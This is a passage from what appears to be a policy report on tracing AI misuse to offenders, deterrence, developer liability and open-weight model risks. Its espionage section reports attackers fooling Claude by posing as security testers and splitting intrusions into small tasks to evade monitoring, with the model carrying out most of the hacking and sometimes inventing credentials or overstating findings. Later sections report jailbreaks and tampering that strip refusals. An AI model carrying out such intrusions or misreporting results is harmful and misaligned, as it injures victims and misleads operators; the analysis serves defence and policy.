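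Finding the person at the keyboard may not be enough either. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between tracing an act to a machine, to the person who carried it out, and to whoever is ultimately responsible. An investigator who identified one of the unwitting employees of the Russian-run research centre in Latin America would still have had to find out who paid for the centre.

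### The chance that a trace reaches a court

Suppose that investigators can tie a scam message to a particular model in 80% of cases. When they can, they find the account 90% of the time. They then identify the person behind the account in half of the cases, and a court can act against 60% of those people. The chance that a scam ends in court is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

In this example, only about one scam in five reaches a court, although each of the four steps succeeds at least half the time. If every case that reaches a court ends in punishment, Becker's condition requires a penalty of more than 1/0.216, or about 4.6, times the gain, which is roughly $23,000 for a scam that brings in $5,000. The four probabilities are invented, and they are probably too high for fraud across borders.

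Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying success rates measured separately would give the wrong overall chance, because offenders who are careless at one step tend to be careless at others. For example, someone who leaves a watermark in their text is also more likely to have paid with their own card.

If the provider verifies its users' identities, investigators might identify the person in 90% of cases instead of 50%. The product would rise to 0.389, and the penalty would only have to exceed about 2.6 times the gain. A perfect watermark would help much less, because raising the chance of finding the model from 80% to 100% gives a product of 0.27, which still requires a penalty of 3.7 times the gain. Improving the least reliable step therefore makes sense, although the improvement may not last if fraudsters respond by buying verified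 accounts.

A second way to identify the offender can help almost as much as an identity check. Without that check, investigators can identify him from AI records in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36% of cases. If they can independently identify him from the money trail in 30%, at least one method works in 1 − 0.64 × 0.7 = 55%. A court can act in 60% of those cases, so the overall chance of punishment is 0.33 and the penalty has to exceed three times the gain to deter him. For fraud, better cooperation between banks and police may therefore be a good substitute for checking every chatbot user.

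Suing the developer requires much less tracing, because the victim has to show that the developer's model was involved and that the developer's conduct legally caused the loss, but not who typed the prompt. If courts accepted causation in 30% of such cases, the chance of success would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, slightly better than the chance of getting the fraudster into court. But causation is hard to prove, because someone else's deliberate crime comes between the developer's conduct and the loss.

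### How much certainty each decision needs

Attribution is a matter of degree. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe it as reducing uncertainty about how an intrusion worked, what kind of attacker carried it out, and who was responsible and why. The uncertainty usually grows as investigators move from the technical details to the motive. A log can show which command an agent ran and when, but it rarely shows who wanted the files the agent stole. How much investigators can establish also depends on their skill, the time they have and how careful the attacker was. Rid and Buchanan therefore want investigators to state how confident they are, as intelligence analysts do.

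Banning an account requires the least certainty, because the provider decides for itself whether a user broke its terms and doesn't need to know the user's name. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. If 1% of those bans were wrong, 114,000 accounts were closed by mistake. That error rate would be intolerable for prison sentences, but it may be tolerable when users lose access to a chatbot and can appeal.

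No fixed standard of proof applies when a government or company publicly accuses a foreign state. Rid and Buchanan observe that governments decide for themselves when an attribution is good enough to act on. The accuser risks its reputation, and perhaps a diplomatic quarrel, but usually doesn't have to convince a judge. In English and American courts, civil claimants generally have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which the law doesn't define as a percentage but which is far above 50%.

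Suppose one of five employees who share an API key used it to write malware, and there is no evidence of which one. Each is 20% likely to be the culprit. The provider can reasonably suspend the key, but no court should hold any of the five responsible. The firm then finds that its door records match one employee, and that such a match is ten times as likely if she did it as if a colleague did. The probability that she did it rises to 10/(10 + 4), or 71%, which would be enough for a civil claim but not for a conviction. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength against her would raise it to 100/(100 + 4), or 96%.

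The attacker's identity can matter even when he isn't the defendant. Customers who sue a company in a US federal court over a data breach have to show that they face a real risk of harm. Eichensehr (2020) notes that judges assessing this risk have assumed the hackers were criminals intent on fraud. If a foreign intelligence service took the data, customers may find it harder to show that anyone will misuse their card numbers.

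### How the police get the records

Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers prepare to trace a text to its source when the police present a warrant. Providers now have procedures for such requests. In the United States, investigators can use a subpoena to obtain account details and a search warrant to obtain prompts and answers. They can also ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they get the legal order.

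OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms, or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic has a similar rule, may reject overly broad requests, and normally notifies the user. Victims can also seek records in a civil case. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas and, where legally possible and appropriate, notifies users before disclosing their data. This notice lets innocent users object, but also gives fraudsters time to move their money.

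Government requests have grown quickly:

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 |

OpenAI's newest figures, in *Trust & transparency*, add 28 emergency requests, bringing the total to 794. That is 11 times the 71 requests OpenAI received in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of requests for account details, 83% of requests for content, and one of ten emergency requests. In the same period, Anthropic provided data in response to 9 of the 22 requests it received for content or account details, and it also received seven preservation requests.

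Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the same half-year, or about 66,000 for every request in the table. Most banned users probably did nothing that the police would investigate, but the ratio suggests that most bans lead to no further action. The number of requests doesn't measure misuse either, since police may request the chats of a suspect who used AI only for things unrelated to the crime. Anthropic reports US national security requests separately, after a one-year delay.

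Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more numerous, and the provider initiates them. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026. Several reports can concern the same user, so the number of people is smaller. According to OpenAI, the reports may include information about the user responsible, and the centre reviews them and passes them to the police.

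A federal search warrant unsealed in Maine in October 2025 shows how investigators can start with a prompt and ask for the account that entered it. An undercover agent was talking to the suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to provide information about the user who had entered them. The investigators had already worked out who the suspect probably was from personal details he had told the agent, so the records mainly supported that identification.

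Police can sometimes trace misuse to a person and find the prompts without help from the model's developer or a provider's logs. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make obscene images of children. According to the prosecutors, Instagram had reported his account for distributing such images, and investigators found thousands of them on his devices, along with the prompts he had used.

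### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Attribution is much harder when the suspect is a state. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a handful of these organisations.

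Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which human operators chose the targets and built a program that split each attack into small technical tasks for separate copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected passwords, used them to reach further systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

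In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. But Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told a congressional hearing under oath in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The attackers had spread the work over many accounts, so each part often looked harmless, and had hidden their location behind a network they controlled. An automated alarm led staff to investigate, and over the next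 ten days they banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Anthropic had good logs of what Claude had done and through which accounts, but its 13-page report didn't explain how the company had concluded that a Chinese state group was responsible. In a shorter summary, Anthropic said only that it had "high confidence". Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, but said he couldn't reveal all the evidence. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets suited the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. Graham later gave Congress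 similar reasons and added that the operators took lunch breaks.

Working hours are weak evidence on their own because Beijing shares a time zone with Singapore, Manila and Perth, and Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake. Investigators still use them to support other evidence. In 2014, US prosecutors pointed out that hackers they identified as Chinese army officers had switched off parts of their system at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. A pause for a holiday narrows the possibilities further, but it can't distinguish an intelligence officer from a private contractor. The overlap with earlier state operations is probably the strongest evidence, but outsiders can't examine it. The published reasons make it likely that the group was based in China, but accepting that the state sponsored it largely requires trusting Anthropic.

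Many security researchers objected to this lack of detail. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's computers, that others can look for in their own systems. Other organisations therefore couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and said the attackers used only standard techniques that defenders could already detect. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the paper didn't even include an "attribution hint".

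Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Sharing them privately can keep an attacker from learning what investigators know, but it doesn't help a small company outside the group. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail makes an accusation more credible and helps others improve the analysis and defend themselves. Anthropic could probably have published some old addresses without revealing much about its methods.

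Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated. Anthropic also corrected its summary a day after publishing it. The summary had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second. The error didn't affect the attribution, but it gave sceptics another reason to ask for the underlying data.

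Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had private ones. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation is that the attackers probably chose Claude because it was good at writing code and working as an agent. Both explanations are guesses about motive, which is where Rid and Buchanan expect the most uncertainty.

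In September 2026, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored activity, which sounds more cautious than its first announcement. It also wrote that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do work that once required a skilled team. That removes a common argument for blaming a state. Anthropic gave outsiders more evidence to check in its case against the Russian espionage group. It published an operator's online name and indicators of compromise, and linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group already described in public reports. Microsoft had independently described the method the group used to attack hotel guests over Wi-Fi.

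Anthropic hasn't publicly named anyone behind the Chinese campaign, so its attribution doesn't identify anyone a court could try. Public exposure can still usefully disrupt an operation for a time, though it doesn't replace an arrest. Rid and Buchanan report that after the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in February 2013, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level for almost 160 days.

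### Agents that act through several services

An agent can use several companies' services to commit one harmful act. The fraudster's agent might write messages with a hosted model, register a fake bank website, rent a server, send the emails and collect the money through a payment service. The police may need records from all five companies. If each company has a 90% chance of still having its records and handing them over, the police have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting the complete set.

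The police need only one good clue to identify a fraudster who spreads his work across five services. If each service independently has a 20% chance of revealing who he is, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Using more services therefore makes him easier to find, even though it makes the act harder to reconstruct. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, exposed the address of his own rented server while working inside a victim's systems. The police lose this advantage if the fraudster opens all five accounts with the same convincing false identity.

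Ansari points out that customer checks designed for a few large computing contracts are harder to apply to huge numbers of small, automated requests. Agent identifiers could help connect those requests. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, partly so that investigators know whom to contact after an incident. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending existing login standards so that an agent can prove which user authorised it and what that user allowed it to do.

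In the scam, the model provider could give the agent signed codes linked to the fraudster's account. The agent would present one to the website registrar, one to the server company and one to the email service, and each would store it with its own records. The police could then take the code from any of these companies to the model provider and use a warrant to learn which account it belonged to. Each company should get a different code, and only the provider should be able to link them, so that companies can't use the codes to track honest users across services.

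Identifiers would mainly strengthen the link between the harmful act and the account. They can't reveal who is behind a stolen account, and a criminal who runs his own agent can leave the identifier out. Websites could refuse agents without an identifier or limit what they can do, but an agent using an ordinary browser may look like a human visitor. Identifiers would probably work best for payments and server rental, where companies already have a reason to check their customers.

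A defendant may also claim that the agent acted on its own. Logs can help investigators test this claim if they distinguish human instructions from the agent's steps. In the espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, but humans had to approve each move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Those approvals are much better evidence of intent than the automated requests, if investigators can identify who gave them.

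### When attribution is likely to succeed

The conditions below assume that investigators consider the harm serious enough to justify the work.

| Conditions | Prospect | How far the trace is likely to get |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, verified account with one user, recent logs, offender in a cooperating country | Likely | To a person whom a court can try |
| Suspect found through money or a platform's report, with prompts on his seized device | Likely, even with an open-weight model | To a person, if other evidence shows that he used the device |
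| One business key with many users and no records of who used it when | Partial | To the business |
| Stolen account or API key | Partial | To the victim of the theft, unless the thief makes a mistake elsewhere |
| State group with many accounts and a hidden location | Partial | To a country or agency, with some stated level of confidence, but rarely to a court |
| Watermarked text whose logs have expired | Partial | To the model, which may support a claim against the developer |
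| Agent using several services that keep compatible identifiers | Partial to likely | To an account, and to a person if the account is genuine |
| Short, unmarked text from an anonymous account, with no logs or payments | Infeasible in most cases | To the account that posted it |
| Open-weight model on a private machine, with no suspect, money trail or identifiable online account | Infeasible in most cases | At best to a family of models |

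## Do punishment and liability deter misuse?

When investigators trace misuse to a person, a court can punish the offender. If they can't identify the offender, or the offender has no money, the victim may sue a company instead, such as the model's developer, its host or the business that built a product on it. Punishment seems to deter best when offenders expect to get caught, and it does little to deter propagandists who work for a foreign state. Liability deters a company less when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns.

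### Crimes committed with a model

Most serious misuse was illegal long before chatbots existed. A fraudster who poses as a bank commits wire fraud under US law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and breaking into a company's computers is a crime even if the intruder uses an AI agent to do it. Prosecutors have to prove what the defendant did and intended, but they don't have to prove anything about the model.

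The law covered fake intimate images less clearly, because many older statutes dealt only with real pictures. In May 2025 the US Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable person without consent. The maximum sentence is two years for an adult victim and three for a minor. Someone who generates such a picture of an adult but never shows it to anyone does not commit this offence.

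The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who had pleaded guilty by mid-April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). He sent fake sexual images to former girlfriends and their families, and threatened to spread them unless the women sent him real ones. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, so a ban from any one of them would have done little to slow him.

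A court later sentenced Strahler to 15 years, 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports. Most of that must reflect his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, since the new offence carries a much shorter sentence. Beck's *The Rabbit Hole* recounts that local police had already arrested him once and served him with an order to stay away from one of the women. He carried on even though he knew the police had his name, and about three months later her colleagues began to receive the images.

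By July 2026 federal prosecutors had charged two more men under the Act. One had allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women. The other's page had at least 2.1 million visits. The FBI identified him without help from an AI company, by linking his profile picture to his driving licence records.

Authorities have also seized at least 16 of the websites in five months. In June the US government seized two that showed fake images of famous women, and French police arrested a man who allegedly helped run them. Prosecutors in New York seized 12 more in September, which used the likenesses of 1,200 people, according to Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*. Johnson (2026), in *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*, reports the seizure of another two in October and the arrest of a suspected administrator.

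Since 19 May 2026, ordinary platforms have also had to remove an intimate image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains. In the first week, the Federal Trade Commission warned 12 companies that they seemed to have no proper process for such requests, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. Counts of letters, sites and defendants show that officials are using the law, but not how many images platforms removed in time, which matters more to the victims.

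### More arrests or longer sentences?

All three defendants were unusually prolific or persistent, and Beck doubts that the Act will do as much about the ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a few pictures. Suppose that 10,000 people in the United States published such fakes in the Act's first 14 months, and that the three who faced federal charges each served two years for it. The average publisher could then expect about five hours in prison. (State prosecutions would add to this, since nearly every state has a law on deepfakes.)

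Congress could double those five hours by doubling the sentence, or prosecutors could do so by charging six people instead of three. Under Becker's condition, the two are equivalent for an offender who is indifferent to risk. Research on crime in general suggests that charging more people would deter more. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of getting caught deters much more than the length of the sentence. In Florida, the expected sentence for a serious crime more than triples when offenders turn 18 and adult courts take over, but the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending fell by only about 2% at that age.

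The closest evidence on computer misuse comes from "booter" services, websites that flood a victim's connection with traffic for a few tens of dollars a month. In a 2019 study, University of Cambridge researchers compared police actions with the number of attacks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single site reduced attacks briefly, while a coordinated FBI operation in December 2018, with many seizures and some arrests, cut them by about a third for at least ten weeks. If deepfake sites are similar, seizing 12 at once will work much better than seizing them one by one, but the police will have to keep doing it. The comparison is too favourable in one respect, because people who lose access to a deepfake site can still make the pictures on their own computers, while booter customers can't easily flood a network from home.

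Hosting a model can make people who misuse it more likely to be caught. Police have arrested several people for using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after the social network X reported them, according to the technology blog Techdirt. News of such arrests probably deters other Grok users more than a longer maximum sentence would.

Some offenders are hard to deter however the law is written. An intelligence officer's own government is unlikely to extradite him, and a scammer in a country with indifferent police is almost as safe. Teenagers who use an app to make fake nude pictures of a classmate are easy to find, but many don't think of it as a crime, and few people want to send them to prison. Schools may well deter them more effectively by explaining how easily such pictures can be traced to whoever made them.

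### What detection costs a propagandist

A provider can't imprison a foreign propagandist, but it can make his work more expensive. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimates by how much. A propagandist who employs people to write short social media posts pays w/L per post, where w is the hourly wage and L the number of posts a person writes in an hour. If a model drafts the posts and a person approves them, each usable post costs on average

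(w/(αL) + IC + λP) / p

Here α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, IC is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. λ is the chance that the provider detects the misuse from any one draft, and P is the cost of starting again after a ban. Everything is divided by p because the propagandist also pays for the drafts he discards, and each one gives the provider another chance to detect him.

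Musser takes his figures for wages ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour) and output (5 to 25 posts an hour) from job adverts and press reports about Russian troll farms. He assumes that reviewing a post is 2 to 10 times faster than writing one, that a draft costs at most 2.4 cents, and that a new account takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. Several governments have run campaigns on the scale of 10 million posts, and accounts linked to Serbia posted roughly 17 million tweets before Twitter removed them. The averages of Musser's ranges give the following costs for a campaign of 10 million posts.

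| How the propagandist gets his posts | Cost per usable post | Cost of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 44 cents | $4.4 million |
| Hosted model, 75% usable, no monitoring | 13.5 cents | $1.3 million |
| Same model, 0.1% of drafts detected | 14.4 cents | $1.4 million |
| Same model, 1% detected | 22.6 cents | $2.3 million |
| Same model, 4% detected | 49.9 cents | $5.0 million |
| Open model, 70% usable, no monitoring | 14.4 cents | $1.4 million |

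Even a poor model saves money in Musser's simulations, which draw 10,000 combinations of values from these ranges. On average, the model becomes worthwhile once a quarter of its drafts are usable (95% interval: 12% to 51%). If 75% are usable, it saves about $3 million over the campaign, although the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

If the propagandist's only alternative is human writers, monitoring can take away everything he saves by using the model, but the provider would have to detect about 4% of drafts (0.9% to 12%). Detecting fewer than one in 1,000 makes almost no difference to him. A higher penalty can replace better detection, because only the product of the detection rate and the penalty (λP) matters. If an identity check forced him to spend $100 on a stolen or borrowed identity after each ban, detecting about one draft in 440 would be enough.

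When the open model in the last row is available, the propagandist switches to it as soon as the provider detects slightly more than one draft in 1,000, and better detection then costs him nothing further. Monitoring can never cost him more than the difference between his best option and his next best. That difference is about $3.1 million if the next best is human writers, but only about one cent per post, or $96,000, if it is the open model.

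Musser's own figure for this comparison is $740,000, with an interval that reaches $3.0 million. That seems to be a mistake, since his formula gives less than $1 million even for the most expensive combination of values in his ranges. His conclusion that an open alternative sharply limits the effect of monitoring is therefore, if anything, too cautious.

Setting up an open model also costs money, so small campaigns stay with the hosted one. If $600 of extra training makes an open model as good as a hosted model that detects 0.1% of drafts, the open one becomes cheaper after roughly 130,000 posts. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million becomes cheaper than using the hosted one only after about 410 million posts.

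### How well the 2023 assumptions have aged

The gap between hosted and open models now matters less than Musser assumed. Open-weight models are only months behind hosted ones, and a short angry comment doesn't require the best model. If both kinds produce usable posts equally often, monitoring can add almost nothing to the cost of a large campaign.

Musser also assumed that a person approves each post. An agent that writes and posts without review would cut the cost to about a cent. It could also open the replacement accounts, which would reduce the penalty from a ban.

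The model underestimates providers in other ways. Providers can link accounts and close thousands at once, and public exposure can set an operation back by much more than two hours of work. Musser also leaves out the cost of building an audience, which he notes can exceed the cost of writing.

The behaviour of real propagandists doesn't fit the model perfectly either. The Russian operators who used VPNs to reach ChatGPT could have avoided OpenAI's investigators by downloading an open model. Musser foresaw this and suggested that propagandists may settle for whatever is convenient. Monitoring hosted models is therefore probably more useful than the table implies, but mainly against people who haven't considered their costs carefully.

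### When a company pays for its user's crime

A victim who sues an AI company in the United States will often have to prove negligence, meaning that the company took less care than a court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that both rules can lead to the right amount of care, but that only strict liability also makes a company consider how much of a risky activity to engage in.

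Suppose the earlier developer, whose model can write malware, expects to earn $20 million by releasing it. Its ideal spending on safeguards was $12 million, which still left an expected harm of $14 million. Under negligence, the developer spends the $12 million and owes nothing more, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it must also pay for the harm, which raises its expected cost to $26 million, so it doesn't release the model. That is the better outcome if the model's total benefit is $20 million. But if honest users would gain another $10 million that the developer can't charge them for, the benefit exceeds the cost and strict liability has blocked a useful model.

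The victim must also prove causation, which takes more than showing that the fraudster used the model. The fraud must also be the kind of harm that the company should have foreseen and guarded against. US courts have sometimes held a landlord liable for leaving a broken lock unrepaired when an attacker later got in. A developer seems to be in much the same position if it knew about a jailbreak for malware and did nothing for months, but not if its model wrote a friendly email about a payment.

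Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks foreseeability is an unworkable test for AI because nearly every human act requires intelligence, so almost any misuse of an intelligent machine is foreseeable in some sense. He points out that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. The comparison works for a scam email, where the model contributes little that a criminal couldn't write himself. It is weaker for malware, because a phone company doesn't write the caller's script, and a developer that hosts its own model can refuse one request without cutting off the customer.

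Ball also worries that victims will sue whichever company is richest. His example is Manus, a Chinese startup's agent that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone harmed through Manus would find Anthropic the easiest target, even if the startup had left out the safeguards. Courts could reduce this problem by asking which company could have prevented the harm most easily. In the bank scam, that is probably the marketing business, which could see its customer's 300 messages, rather than the cloud company that rented out the machines.

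Cases against xAI may provide some early answers. Around the turn of 2026, Grok users made large numbers of images that undressed real people, including children, and Techdirt reports that several victims are suing the company. Tracing is easier than usual because Grok made many of the images in public replies on X, which belongs to the same group. The harder issue is whether the user's request relieves the company of responsibility. In July 2026, xAI sued a user whom police had arrested. The lawsuit may help the company's public image, but a judgment against one man is unlikely to bring in much money.

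Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology itself, and xAI has sued to block the law. Techdirt doesn't defend the apps but calls the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. If the courts agree, victims there will depend more on lawsuits and prosecutions.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as a criminal's exploiting the defect, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

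The victim still has to show a defect, damage and a link between them, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove, was never adopted.

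The directive covers some kinds of misuse much better than others. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data. A woman who becomes ill after classmates circulate a fake nude of her might have a claim against the app's maker. The bank's customers wouldn't, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. A company whose files an extortionist stole wouldn't either, because it isn't an individual.

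### Three proposals and a harm nobody can pay for

Reformers disagree about whether developers should face more liability or less. The choice matters most for catastrophes, where ordinary lawsuits are weakest. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody uses its model to do $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk for $100 million a year would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year, so society should want it installed.

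Under **strict or no-fault liability**, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. But the developer can lose only the $50 billion it has, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. The safeguard would halve that loss, saving $25 million, but it costs four times as much as it saves, so the developer doesn't buy it. After an attack, victims would receive at most ten cents for each dollar of harm. Ball cites estimates that lawyers and other costs take about half of what US courts award, which would leave victims with at most about five cents.

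The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller harm, one the developer can pay for, shows that it was also risking a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still has money. This could work if smaller incidents come before disasters, but a first attack with a new pathogen may come without one.

**A safe harbour** would protect developers who met certified standards from claims over users' misuse. In Ball's version, the government licenses several private bodies that write safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining is voluntary. A certified developer loses its protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it stops complying. If the government finds that a private body ignored violations, it can withdraw that body's licence, and every developer the body certified then loses protection.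 This should discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

Ball's scheme lets auditors demand safeguards before anyone gets hurt, but its weakness is that joining is voluntary. Protection from a $50 million expected loss is worth at most $50 million a year, so our developer would refuse to join if the scheme required the $100 million safeguard. It might still join for protection against ordinary claims, or because large customers insisted on the certificate. But if victims rarely win such claims anyway, that protection isn't worth much, and the private bodies can't ask for much in return. Ball's scheme therefore relies on the lawsuits he wants to replace. And if a certified developer honestly complied but its model still contributed to the attack, the victims would get nothing from the developer.

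Compulsory insurance brings in money that the developer doesn't have and gives an insurer a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, argues against a broad requirement that mostly covers routine claims, because markets already punish many of those failures. It recommends a narrow requirement for catastrophes, ideally met through a single mutual insurer owned by the few leading developers. Each developer would then pay for the others' disasters and have a reason to monitor the others. The proposal would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, since such an insurer adds no outside money or independent inspector.

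In the example, the insurer would gain from requiring the safeguard only if its policy covered at least $200 billion, since halving a one in 1,000 chance of that loss is worth $100 million a year. Insurers worldwide usually pay less than $200 billion a year for natural disasters. A smaller policy would still compensate some victims quickly, and a specialised insurer might discover cheaper safeguards that are worth buying even with less cover.

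Governments have dealt with nuclear accidents partly by letting private insurance pay up to a ceiling and covering losses above it. Tran considers similar funds for AI, but doubts whether taxpayers should back a private technology whose public benefits are less clear. A fund would help victims, including those in countries whose courts can't reach the developer, but it would make the developer more careful only if the developer's contributions rose with the risk it created. For a harm this large, the most direct solution is a law that requires the $100 million safeguard. Such a law works even if the developer has few assets, but only if the regulator can tell that this safeguard is worth its price.

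## What remains possible when a model's weights are public?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer stop misuse through access tiers, bans, its own logs or withdrawal of the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of these options as permanent. The remaining protections are any safeguards the developer built into the weights beforehand, any checks hosting companies choose to make, and defences outside AI, such as a bank's. Most of the important decisions therefore have to come before release.

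The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai protected the model by screening risky requests, monitoring its work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and they are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but others have found much the same. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the earlier GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

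Watermarking remains partly possible. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the program that adds the text watermarks described earlier, but a developer can instead train the model itself to use the marked words more often, which builds the watermark into the weights. Retraining the model for another purpose will probably weaken this watermark, so it is most useful against people who don't alter the model. It can also identify only the model that produced a text, not the account of the person who used it.

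Hosting companies keep some control because the best open-weight models are large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, far more than a laptop's memory. Most users have to rent machines or go to a company that runs the model as a service and can filter and log their requests. A company that only rents out machines usually knows who the customer is but doesn't see the prompts. This control weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI from at most a year earlier.

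### Models that refuse and models that don't know

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model, with 40 trials per kind, and had an automated judge grade the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. To exclude badly damaged models, they counted only cases where the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

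The score measures how helpful an answer looks, not whether it would work. Most of the models also had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a model that small may produce little that would help an attacker, even after it stops refusing. Developers should still assume that a downloaded model will answer any question it can.

The alternative is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some with that text filtered out. The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which caught about 8% of the main training text. A small classifier then restored the flagged documents it classified as harmless, using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.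 The strictest version of the filter skipped this second stage and removed every flagged document.

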